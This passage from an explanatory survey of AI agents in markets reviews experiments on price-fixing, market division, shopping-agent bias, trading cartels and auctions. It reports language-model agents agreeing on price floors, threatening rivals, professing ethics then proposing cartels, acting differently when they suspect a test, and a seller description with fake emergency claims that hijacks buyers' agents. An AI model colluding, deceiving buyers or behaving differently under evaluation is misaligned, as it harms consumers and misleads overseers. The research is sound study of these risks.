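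The goal of finishing first may explain it better. TechRepublic describes each model's mission as making more money than the others. An agent pursuing only a higher rank gains nothing from a cartel that raises every balance equally, but it could gain a lot by persuading its rivals to charge a high price and then undercutting them. The instructions for the solo test mention only the agent's own balance, so it is unclear how far the agents treated the Arena as a contest.

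### Price floors within three rounds

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler test in which three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

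Sellers in a cartel must keep to a common price as well as agree on one. With eight sellers of identical goods, the trigger strategy requires a discount factor of at least 0.875, and a shared channel does not lower that threshold. Anthropic reports that the agents agreed on price floors, but not how long they kept to them.

When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone do not establish it, because Bertrand competition would also bring all the sellers to one price, about the wholesale price of 10. The margin above 10 matters more, and Anthropic does not report it.

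In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations. That similarity could help copies agree on a price quickly, but it could also lead them to abandon the agreement together. Agents working for different firms would have different instructions and histories, and often different models, so Anthropic expects them to behave less uniformly.

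Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of messages on collusion. They used language models as sellers in a continuous double auction, a market where buyers and sellers post offers at any time and trade when two offers meet. Sellers colluded more when they could communicate with each other. Their tendency to collude also varied between models and changed when authority figures monitored them or put them under time pressure. This study provides better evidence that messages cause collusion than the Arena games do, because it compared sellers with and without a channel, while agents in the Arena games can always write to each other.

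### Models that suspect a test

The agents in the Arena often recognised that they were in a simulation, which could make them more or less likely to collude. Opus 4.8 sometimes justified price-fixing by saying that the simulation permitted it, and at other times declined because collusion was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it refused mainly to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons for refusing.

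Ethical statements did not reliably predict behaviour either. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and suggested dividing the products between sellers. GPT-4's assurance to Fish and colleagues that it would not collude was similarly uninformative.

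Newer models may be even better at recognising a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, summarises Andon Labs' November 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.2 in the solo version. The model identified the task as a benchmark and recalled from the published paper that each product had a set price elasticity, reference price and base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It ordered in small quantities, paid about 40% more for the same goods and finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of this to excessive caution.

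If a model treats every email as a possible trap, its refusal to fix prices in a simulation may not carry over to a real market. A small experiment with a different kind of task gives some reason to worry about this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative.

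Test awareness is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's audits examine a model's internal activity in test conversations to measure how often it treats the situation as a test and lets that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a rate of 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Such a small increase could hardly explain why Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 never did, unless the Arena made Opus 5.5 far more likely to suspect a test than the audit did. Repeating the Arena games with and without peralice's extra line would test this fairly directly.

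## Divided markets and dominant sellers

In market division, sellers avoid competing by each withdrawing from part of the market and leaving it to a rival. Some Vending-Bench agents arranged this by email. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would divide markets without being able to message each other.

### Two firms and two products

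The market has two firms, and each can make products A and B. Firm 1 makes A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while firm 2 makes A for 50 and B for 40. The firms choose quantities, as in Cournot competition, and the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Each agent saw its own quantities, market shares and profits, along with market prices, for up to 15 past rounds, and it kept notes between rounds. It did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

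The experiment tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and both firms always used the same model. In the run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, two GPT-4.1 agents ended up making one product each. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of its competitive level.

Many of the models divided the market, but only a few also kept output low enough to hurt buyers. A calculation with the experiment's numbers shows that sellers can divide a market without raising its prices.

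### When specialisation helps buyers

At the competitive benchmark, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. More than a third of all units come from the firm with the higher cost for that product. If each firm made only its lower-cost product, each of those units would cost 10 less to make. Whether buyers gain depends on how much the specialised firms then produce.

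| Outcome | Output of each product | Price | Consumer surplus per product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 73.3 | 63.3 | 1,344 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes one product and acts as a monopolist | 60 | 70 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Each firm makes one product and its rival's cost limits the price | 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Each firm makes 80 of one product and 5 of the other | 85 | 57.5 | 1,806 | 1,438 |

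The second row shows harmful division. The firms save about 267 in production costs on each product, but buyers lose 444. The third row shows efficient specialisation, which would happen if the firms competed on price. The low-cost firm would charge just under 50, and its rival could not match that without making a loss. Each product has a single seller in both rows, so the HHI is 10,000 in both, but the price is 70 in the second row and 50 in the third.

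The last row comes from an early version of the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that those agents often settled on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. They had almost completely divided the market, yet buyers paid less than at the competitive benchmark.

Cost savings cannot explain all the division, however. Lin and colleagues also ran the market with costs of 49 and 50. That difference is so small that the lower-cost firm for each product should make only about 51% of that product's sales at the competitive benchmark, but two GPT-4.1 agents still split the products between them.

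### Why the firms stayed out

A firm that has stopped making a product could make money by starting again. If firm 1 makes 60 units of A, firm 2 can add 20 units, which lowers the price from 70 to 60 and earns firm 2 an extra 200 in that round. Under a trigger strategy, it would then lose 356 in every later round. Staying out is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 200/556, or 0.36, so even rather impatient firms could keep the market divided.

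Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market they had left, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent did write a reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation". But the researchers never tested how a rival would respond by forcing a firm to return, and a firm might stay out for other reasons. The prompt suggested that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified, especially when its cost was high. Overproduction by the rival would also have discouraged a return. If a rival makes 80 units of the product it can make more cheaply, the other firm's best reply is to make 10, which earns only 50.

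The notes of a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent also point to ordinary competition. When its rival cut output of a product the agent had abandoned, the agent considered making it again. The market division therefore resembles a cartel in some runs and may be one, but the experiment does not show that the agents enforced it.

### A written ban and an outside enforcer

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reran the market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs each. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt also contained a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, and a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored.

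In the third, a separate program monitored the firms' quantities and market shares. A firm that seemed to be dividing the market first received a warning. If it continued, it paid fines that rose from 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and it could be suspended from the market. Before each decision, both firms received a notice of their current status and how to restore good standing.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their competitive levels. They call a score of 4 severe collusion.

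| | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ban made little difference overall, and its effect varied by model. With 15 runs per condition, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. The enforcer issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took some action in 81 of its 90 runs.

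Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a ban does not bind an agent that is trying to maximise profit. They express deterrence as

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example above, perfect division adds 356 to a firm's profit each round. A fine of 35% of its profit is 630, which would deter division if the chance of paying it were at least 56% per round. With a fine of 100%, a chance of 20% would be enough. The written ban carried no penalty, so S was zero.

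That explanation is probably incomplete, because a ban alone has worked in other markets. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents cut their prices almost to cost. A seller that sets prices can obey such an instruction by charging less. The ban in the two-product market was harder to follow, because firms were forbidden to specialise but also told to maximise their own profit given market conditions. When a rival is flooding one product, a firm maximises its profit by specialising in the other.

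The enforcer's notices were clearer, since they told firms to diversify across products. Some of the improvement may have come from this advice and the regular feedback. Running the market with the notices but without the fines would show how much.

A more serious problem is that the scores ignore prices. A run in which each firm made 80 units of one product and 5 of the other would count as severe collusion, even though buyers would pay less than the competitive price. Conversely, a run in which each firm made 30 units of each product would score 0. Yet the price would be 70, the same as under perfect division, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than at the competitive benchmark.

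Profits suggest that the first kind of error was common. Without rules, the two firms together earned 79,829 per run on average, about what they would have earned in 28 rounds of competitive play. Agents could see the last 30 rounds, so the runs probably lasted at least that long. If so, the firms earned less than competitive firms would have, and much of the "severe collusion" may have been specialisation and overproduction. The experiment gives good evidence that fines and notices can stop firms from specialising, but it does not show that buyers paid less.

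### Holding back output together

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, measured prices in a market where all firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make and how much to invest in lowering its costs. GPT-4 reached the competitive benchmark in all three runs against a program that always played the competitive quantity, and did so again against one that always chose the most profitable reply to the previous round. But when two GPT-4 agents faced each other, they made much less, sometimes only half the competitive quantity. Average prices over nine runs ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level, and occasionally prices doubled.

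Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents were deliberately colluding, partly because they chose nearly the best level of investment. But that level was almost always the maximum allowed, so it was much easier to find than the best quantity. The agents' success against the two programs is better evidence that they could optimise. Still, a rival that is also experimenting is harder to learn from than one that follows a fixed rule. Nor did anyone force an agent to raise output to see whether the other would punish it.

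The market also made restricting output unusually attractive. The price is 100 divided by total output, so the firms' joint revenue is 100 however little they produce. Every joint cut in output lowers costs without reducing revenue, so there is no monopoly price at which further cuts stop raising joint profit.

In a larger market, five GPT-4 firms started with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Prices were 12–32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than its competitive quantity and earned more than twice its competitive profit. Its extra output was too small to lower the price much, so it could benefit from the others' cuts without cutting its own output.

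The researchers then replaced the largest firm with the program that chose its best reply each round. Prices fell, and they returned almost to the competitive level when the program ran the two largest firms. If a large firm expands output whenever its rivals cut theirs, the rivals have little to gain from cutting. This would be difficult to adopt as a policy, because a regulator would have to know each firm's best reply and force the firm to choose it.

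### Buyers' agents with the same habits

Firms that divide a market or hold back output all benefit from the arrangement. A seller can become dominant without cooperation from its rivals. For example, if many people shop through agents that share a bias, a seller favoured by that bias could win most of the trade.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and place orders. Each customer's agent has to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

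Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal in some conditions. The researchers describe the advantage of replying first as 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

This bias would not by itself make anyone dominant. If three equally good businesses take turns at replying first, each still gets about a third of the orders. One of them has to be first consistently, for instance because it runs faster software. Businesses would then have more reason to invest in quick replies than in better food or lower prices. (A seller can also gain from changing its prices faster than its rivals, but that advantage does not depend on a biased buyer.)

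When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more businesses that were unsuitable and accept their early proposals.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler decision. A model saw a mock online shop page with eight products in two rows of four, and chose one. The researchers shuffled the products between trials so that no product could win just because of its position on the page. Sales were still uneven. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some brands of stapler were never chosen.

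A product's position also affected how often AI models picked it. The researchers estimated this effect with a logit model much like the one used for the pricing markets. Their estimates can be used to calculate how often an AI model would pick the product in the top-left corner if all eight were identical. An unbiased AI model would pick it 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Chooses the top row | Chooses the top-left product |
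|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 13% |

A seller in the top-left corner would therefore do extremely well if every buyer used GPT-4.1, but its share would be about 21% if buyers were split equally between the three models. The risk that one seller dominates depends on both how biased each model is and how many buyers rely on the same one.

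The two studies found different effects of position on agents' choices. In the Microsoft market, the leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses wherever they appeared in the search results. Those agents could contact businesses before deciding, whereas the agents in the mock shop chose directly from the page. Allouah and colleagues found position effects even when they replaced the page with a plain list of data, and telling an agent to ignore position did not reduce these effects much.

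Sellers can also adapt to these agents. When Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Only a quarter of the rewrites produced a significant gain, so rewriting seems to offer an occasional advantage rather than a reliable way to take over a market.

### A better negotiator

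A seller could also gain by having a stronger model negotiate for it. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had a $100 budget. After a short interview about what the employee wanted, the agent negotiated on its own. In the version whose deals the employees carried out by exchanging the goods, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

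Three other versions of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

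The participants did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

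Opus users received a larger share of the gains from trade, as some models did in Lee's pricing experiment, but no single seller dominated this market. The price differences may be slightly overstated, because Anthropic could not randomise which deals the agents made, and Opus agents may have found better opportunities. The survey result is more worrying for the long run. People who don't notice that their agent bargains badly have no reason to replace it, so a gap of a few dollars per deal could persist.

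### When the platform learns the bias

An online marketplace decides the order in which shopping agents see products, so it can exploit their biases more directly than any seller can. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that all used Q-learning. The platform chose how much weight its ranking gave to quality and to sellers' payments, and which product got a recommendation badge. Prices were fixed, and sellers chose how much to pay the platform and how heavily to adapt their descriptions to the shopping agent.

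Affonso measured buyers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. This gain averaged 0.303 per purchase when the platform honestly ranked products by quality and sellers did not manipulate their descriptions.

| Who learns | Change in buyers' gain |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, buyers benefited, because the better sellers had higher profits per sale and could afford more persuasive descriptions. When the platform learned too, it sold good positions to whoever paid most, and the descriptions then helped weaker products. If the two effects had been independent, the total loss would have been 17.4%, less than half the actual loss.

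Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. As the paper acknowledges, it lacks the enforcement that defines tacit collusion between rivals, because neither the platform nor the sellers are tempted to cheat. Both profit from the same weakness in the buyer.

The size of the harm depends heavily on how Affonso modelled the shopping agent, which is a formula rather than a language model. The formula adds 1.30 to a product's score for first place and 1.20 for a badge, while the part of the score based on quality and price differs by only about 0.05 between the best and worst products. Affonso based the position bonus partly on the mock-shop experiment and treated Gemini's bias as similar to Claude's, although Gemini's was much weaker.

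The agent gives quality so little weight that, without any of the bonuses in the formula, it chooses almost at random. Buyers then gain only about 0.14 per purchase, less than the 0.191 they gained when the platform and sellers were exploiting the agent. The 37.1% loss is therefore relative to a platform that uses the same bias to steer buyers towards the best product.

The exploitation did not produce a dominant seller either. Under the formula, on an honest platform that also awards the best seller the badge, that seller gets about 61% of sales and the worst gets about 5.5%. When the platform ranked by payments, the worst seller's share rose to 18.6%, slightly more than an equal share. The simulation is stronger evidence that the platform has power over sellers than that any one seller dominates the others.

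### Driving rivals out

A seller can also become dominant through predatory pricing, which means charging less than cost until its rivals leave and then raising the price. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 50 per unit, and the price is again 100 minus half of total output. Each earns 556 per round at the competitive benchmark. One firm then produces 110 units, which pushes the price down to 45. It loses 550 per round, while its rival stops producing and eventually closes permanently. The survivor then earns the monopoly profit of 1,250 per round.

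With a discount factor of 0.95, this plan is profitable only if the rival gives up within nine rounds. If the rival can return as soon as the price rises, the plan is never profitable. An experiment on predation therefore needs a market where sellers can go out of business and cannot easily come back.

In most simulated markets, sellers are never forced out for good. The firms studied by Lin and colleagues could return to a product in any round, and all six of Affonso's sellers stayed until the end. Vending-Bench Arena is better suited to studying predation because its agents can go bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 did threaten a rival there with a price war that the rival could not survive, but the threat was meant to enforce a price agreement, so it is weak evidence that an agent would learn predation. None of these experiments shows agents deliberately selling at a loss until a rival closed and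 then raising their prices.

In the Microsoft market, Bansal and colleagues tested another form of exclusion. They gave one business a description containing fake emergency instructions, which claimed that its competitors were under investigation or had been shut down over food poisoning. Attacks of this kind often diverted all payments to the dishonest business when customers used GPT-4o or certain small open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them almost completely. Because the researchers wrote the false claims themselves, the test shows that exclusion can work against some buyers' agents, but it doesn't show that sellers' agents would discover the tactic.

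### Did the seller earn its position?

A seller may have most of the market because it has lower costs or a better product. To check whether bias is responsible instead, a researcher can give the seller's favorable placement to another seller. In Affonso's formula, the best product gets about 61% of sales when it has first place and the badge. If the worst product gets them instead, and all the others move down one place, the worst product gets about 59%. So nearly all of the best seller's lead on the honest platform came from its placement and badge, even though it deserved that lead.

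Bansal and colleagues could test for bias this way because they controlled what customers wanted. Their simulated customers gained nothing from a faster reply, so preferring the first reply could only be a mistake. A real customer who needs a plumber tonight might reasonably prefer the one who answers first.

The mock shop results are harder to interpret. The researchers shuffled the products, so position can't explain why Claude chose one watch so often, but that watch may have been the best choice for a typical person. To tell, the researchers would need to know what buyers would choose with the same information. Their simplest tests avoid this problem by making all the products identical except for price or rating. In those tests, GPT-4.1 still failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time when the discount was small. A seller with slightly lower costs may therefore gain less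 from cutting its price than it would with careful human buyers.

Anthropic compared sales of the same items, so the price gap reflects the agents more than the goods. It is less clear whether a better negotiator has earned its gains. When the seller gets an extra $2.68, the buyer pays $2.68 more for the same product. The additional deals could be a service if they matched people with things they wanted, but some may only have taken trade away from people represented by Haiku.

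Exclusion needs a different test, which compares the seller's price with its costs. In the two-product market, a firm that makes A for 40 and sells it for just under 50 takes all the trade from a rival whose cost is 50. Another firm with a cost of 40 could match that price and still make a profit, so the seller is winning through efficiency. A firm that makes A for 50 and sells it for 45 would drive out even an equally efficient rival. If it raised its price once the rival had gone, that would be strong evidence of predation.

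Dominance also has to last, and these experiments provide little evidence on whether it would. The Microsoft market did not change over time, and the employees' market lasted only a week. In the mock shop, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted sales between products and changed the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row. A seller that is dominant because of one model's bias could lose its position when the next version is released.

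## Trading and bidding agents

Speculators in a financial market want to buy an asset for less than it is worth, or sell it for more, before other people learn what they know. Their orders reveal that knowledge, because heavy buying pushes up the price. If several speculators know the same thing, each one's orders worsen the price for the others, and they would all earn more if they all traded less. A cartel of speculators would therefore limit its orders, much as firms in a Cournot market limit output.

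### Trading on private information

The economist Albert Kyle modeled this kind of trading in 1985 with three kinds of participant. Informed traders know what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of everyone's orders. It cannot tell who placed which orders, but it raises the price when buying is heavy, because heavy buying suggests good news.

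Suppose there are two informed traders. Let v be the difference between the asset's true value and its average value, x₁ and x₂ the traders' orders, and u the noise traders' total order. The price, also measured from the average value, is

p = λ(x₁ + x₂ + u)

where λ is the price impact of one extra unit. Trader 1 earns (v − p)x₁. Noise is zero on average, so a trader who looks only at current profit should order x₁ = (v/λ − x₂)/2. When both do this, each orders v/(3λ). A cartel would order v/(4λ) each.

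The market maker chooses λ so that the price is its best estimate of the value v. When the traders compete, λ is 0.47 if noise orders vary as much as v does (unit depth). A trader's intensity is its order per unit of v. The table uses Tran and Yu's benchmarks, which hold λ at this competitive level, and adds the case where one trader cheats.

| Situation, with v = 1 | Intensity | Average price | Expected profit |
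|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.236 |
| Both keep to the cartel | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.265 |
| One cheats: the cheat | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.298 |
| One cheats: the other | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.199 |

The cartel earns 12.5% more than the competitive profit. In the two-seller logit market, the gain from full collusion is about 50%. If the market maker adjusted λ to the cartel's smaller orders, the cartel's gain would be only about 6%. The cartel also makes the price less useful to everyone else, because the price reflects half of the news instead of two-thirds.

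The traders see only the price. If they could also see each other's orders, a trigger strategy would sustain this cartel at any discount factor above 0.53. With v = 1, cheating raises the price by 0.125, while noise typically moves it by 0.47 in either direction, so one period's price is very weak evidence of whether anyone cheated. Reducing the noise doesn't make cheating easier to detect, because informed traders then have less noise to hide their orders and shrink them in proportion.

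### Punishment in quiet markets

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. They also added investors who ignore news and buy more of the asset the further its price falls below its average value. The parameter ξ measures how strongly these investors respond to the price. When ξ is large, they absorb most of the orders, and the price impact is about 1/ξ regardless of how much noise there is. Informed traders then don't need to shrink their orders when noise is low, so cheating becomes visible.

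The main simulations used ξ = 500. With v = 1, each member of a two-member cartel would order 125 units, and a member that cheated would do best by ordering about 188. Dou and colleagues compared two levels of noise, in which noise orders typically amounted to 0.1 units or 100 units. Only the larger noise orders can hide the extra 63 units.

Each program chose one of 15 order sizes based on the current asset's value and the previous period's value and price. With low noise, the profit index Δ averaged about 0.75, which meant profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. The programs traded cautiously when the last price had moved only moderately with the value. After a bigger move they traded aggressively, then soon returned to cautious trading. Green and Porter's theory of price wars describes the same pattern.

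The economists tested for punishment by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the programs. A shock of about 0.25% of a program's usual order caused no reaction on average. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to aggressive trading of about the same strength, as one would expect if the programs react only to shocks above a threshold. The reaction was much weaker a period later. When the economists forced one program to trade too much, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and earned less than usual.

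Two further results suggest that this punishment keeps the orders small. When the programs could not see the last price, Δ fell to zero. In numerical tests, no small change of strategy would have raised profits. This is good evidence of an enforced cartel, although the strategies were not best responses in every possible situation.

Early in training, rivals choose at random, and aggressive orders earn the most. As random choices fade, all the programs trade aggressively and earn little, so their estimates of the profit from aggressive orders fall. Eventually, after a moderate price move, the estimate for a cautious order is higher. When every program places a cautious order, profits are good and the price again moves moderately, which reinforces the choice. After a large price move, the programs still trade aggressively, because that is the best reply to one another's aggressive orders.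 They do this without working out that a rival has cheated.

### Bad luck in noisy markets

With high noise, profits were again well above the competitive level, but neither program punished the other for trading more. When one program was made to do so, it gained at its rival's expense, the rival did not react, and the first program then went back to its cautious orders. The outcome therefore resembled that of a cartel, although the programs had not formed one.

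Dou and colleagues trace it to a different learning error from the ones behind high prices among sellers. Suppose v is 1 and the rival places the competitive order of 167 units. A program earns about 56 on average by ordering 167 too, and about 52 by ordering 125. Noise typically shifts the profit on the larger order by 33 and on the smaller one by 25, because its effect on profit is proportional to the size of the order. The program therefore has to detect a difference of 4 in average profit among much larger swings.

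Bad luck distorts the program's estimates for longer than good luck does. If noise traders happen to buy when the program buys, the price rises and the program may lose heavily. It then lowers its estimate for that order and stops choosing it, so the estimate is rarely corrected. After good luck, it keeps choosing the order, and further experience corrects the estimate. Results from large orders vary more, so the program is more likely to abandon them. Dou and colleagues call this trading error over-pruning, and synchronous updating removes it.

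| | Low noise and large ξ | High noise or small ξ |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps orders small | Punishment after large price moves | Abandoned aggressive orders |
| Effect of more noise on Δ | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of more weight on future profit | Δ rises | Almost none |
| Effect of more traders | Δ falls, from four traders upwards | Δ falls |

Profits are therefore lowest at intermediate levels of noise. The discount factor has different effects under the two mechanisms, which supports the distinction between them, since only punishment depends on patience.

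Both mechanisms make prices less informative, push them further from the asset's true value and make the market less liquid, meaning a given order moves the price more. With low noise, each program earned about 54 per period, all of it from the investors who ignored news. With high noise, the programs earned about the same, but roughly a fifth of it came from noise traders.

The economists nicknamed the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Rogelberg (2025), in the Fortune article *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, applied the word "cartels" to the second, which involves no enforcement. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion when the programs have no agreement and no intent. Tacit collusion requires neither, so the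 objection is weak for quiet markets, where the programs punish deviations. It is stronger for noisy markets, because traders who are merely too timid also meet Dou and colleagues' definition of collusion. That definition requires only that profits exceed the competitive level and that a trader could gain for a while by deviating at the others' expense.

The distinction matters for regulation because restricting what programs remember could prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that cruder programs may abandon aggressive orders even more readily. Firms may not correct the error themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, the programs also learned how much weight to give recent experience, which determines how accurately they learn. They often settled on weights that made learning less accurate, even though one program could have gained by learning more accurately while its rival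 stayed the same.

These programs take even longer to settle than the ones that set prices, needing between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second around the clock, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds train trading programs in simulated markets first, which avoids the wait but does not solve the problem of unfamiliar rivals.

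### Speculators that plan ahead

The same economists have since studied programs that anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how such programs learned to manipulate prices together. The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising.

Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The speculators buy enough to push the price to 115, and buying by trend followers raises it to 120. The speculators then sell to the trend followers as the price falls back to 110. They profit from both the news and the bubble they helped create, at the trend followers' expense.

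This is harder to sustain than trading less. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles. Once the price has reached 120, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so the plan may collapse just when it is most valuable. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who spoiled it. In the simulations, planning programs overcame both obstacles by using more elaborate price triggers, and when trend following was strong, they learned to create and exploit bubbles.

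Goldstein regards this as a greater threat to stability than ordinary collusion, because it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative. The price path in Goldstein's paper shows the programs buying and then selling together, but it doesn't show whether a speculator who sold early would have lost by it. Forcing a speculator to sell early would test this, as the forced trades did in the simpler market.

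Goldstein also argues that results from such experiments should carry over to real markets, because the programs cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learning program, though some language models recognised Vending-Bench as a simulation. But real markets also contain traders who, unlike the simulated trend followers, change their methods when they lose money.

### How auction rules change the bids

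Programs that act as market makers can charge well above competitive prices even after long training, according to HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*. Requiring smaller price steps, a standard way to encourage competition, can have the opposite effect.

Auctions show more clearly how rules affect learning. In a 2022 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had Q-learning programs bid against each other repeatedly, as advertisers do for space on web pages. The programs could not communicate, unlike the sellers in the double auction with messages. They learned to bid far below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the highest losing bid.

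Suppose two bidders each value an advertising slot at 1, and one of them bids 0.30. The table shows what the other would earn.

| Other bidder's bid | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In the first-price auction, the best bid is just above the rival's. Banchio and Skrzypacz argue that this helps the programs return to low bids after experimenting. Outbidding raises bids for a while, but two programs that both bid 0.90 earn only 0.05 each on average, so their estimates of the payoff from high bids fall. Both programs can then switch back to low bids at about the same time, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game.

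In the second-price auction, a bid of 0.90 costs no more than a bid of 0.35 against this rival, and it still wins if the rival raises its bid to 0.60, so the programs gain nothing by bidding just above each other. High bids also look best from the start. Against a rival whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bid of b earns b(1 − b) on average in a first-price auction, which is highest at 0.5. In a second-price auction it earns b − b²/2, which keeps rising up to a bid of 1.

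Telling bidders the winning bid after each first-price auction made bidding more competitive. A program given the bid it had to beat can calculate what its other possible bids would have earned, which is the information synchronous updating requires. Suppose two programs both bid 0.20 for an item worth 1, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. Each can calculate that bidding 0.25 would have earned 0.75, so it raises its bid. The same calculation keeps raising bids until little profit is left. Google began giving advertisers similar information when it moved to first-price auctions. As with feedback to sellers, providing this information could backfire if an enforced cartel were keeping bids low.

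### Bidding to supply electricity

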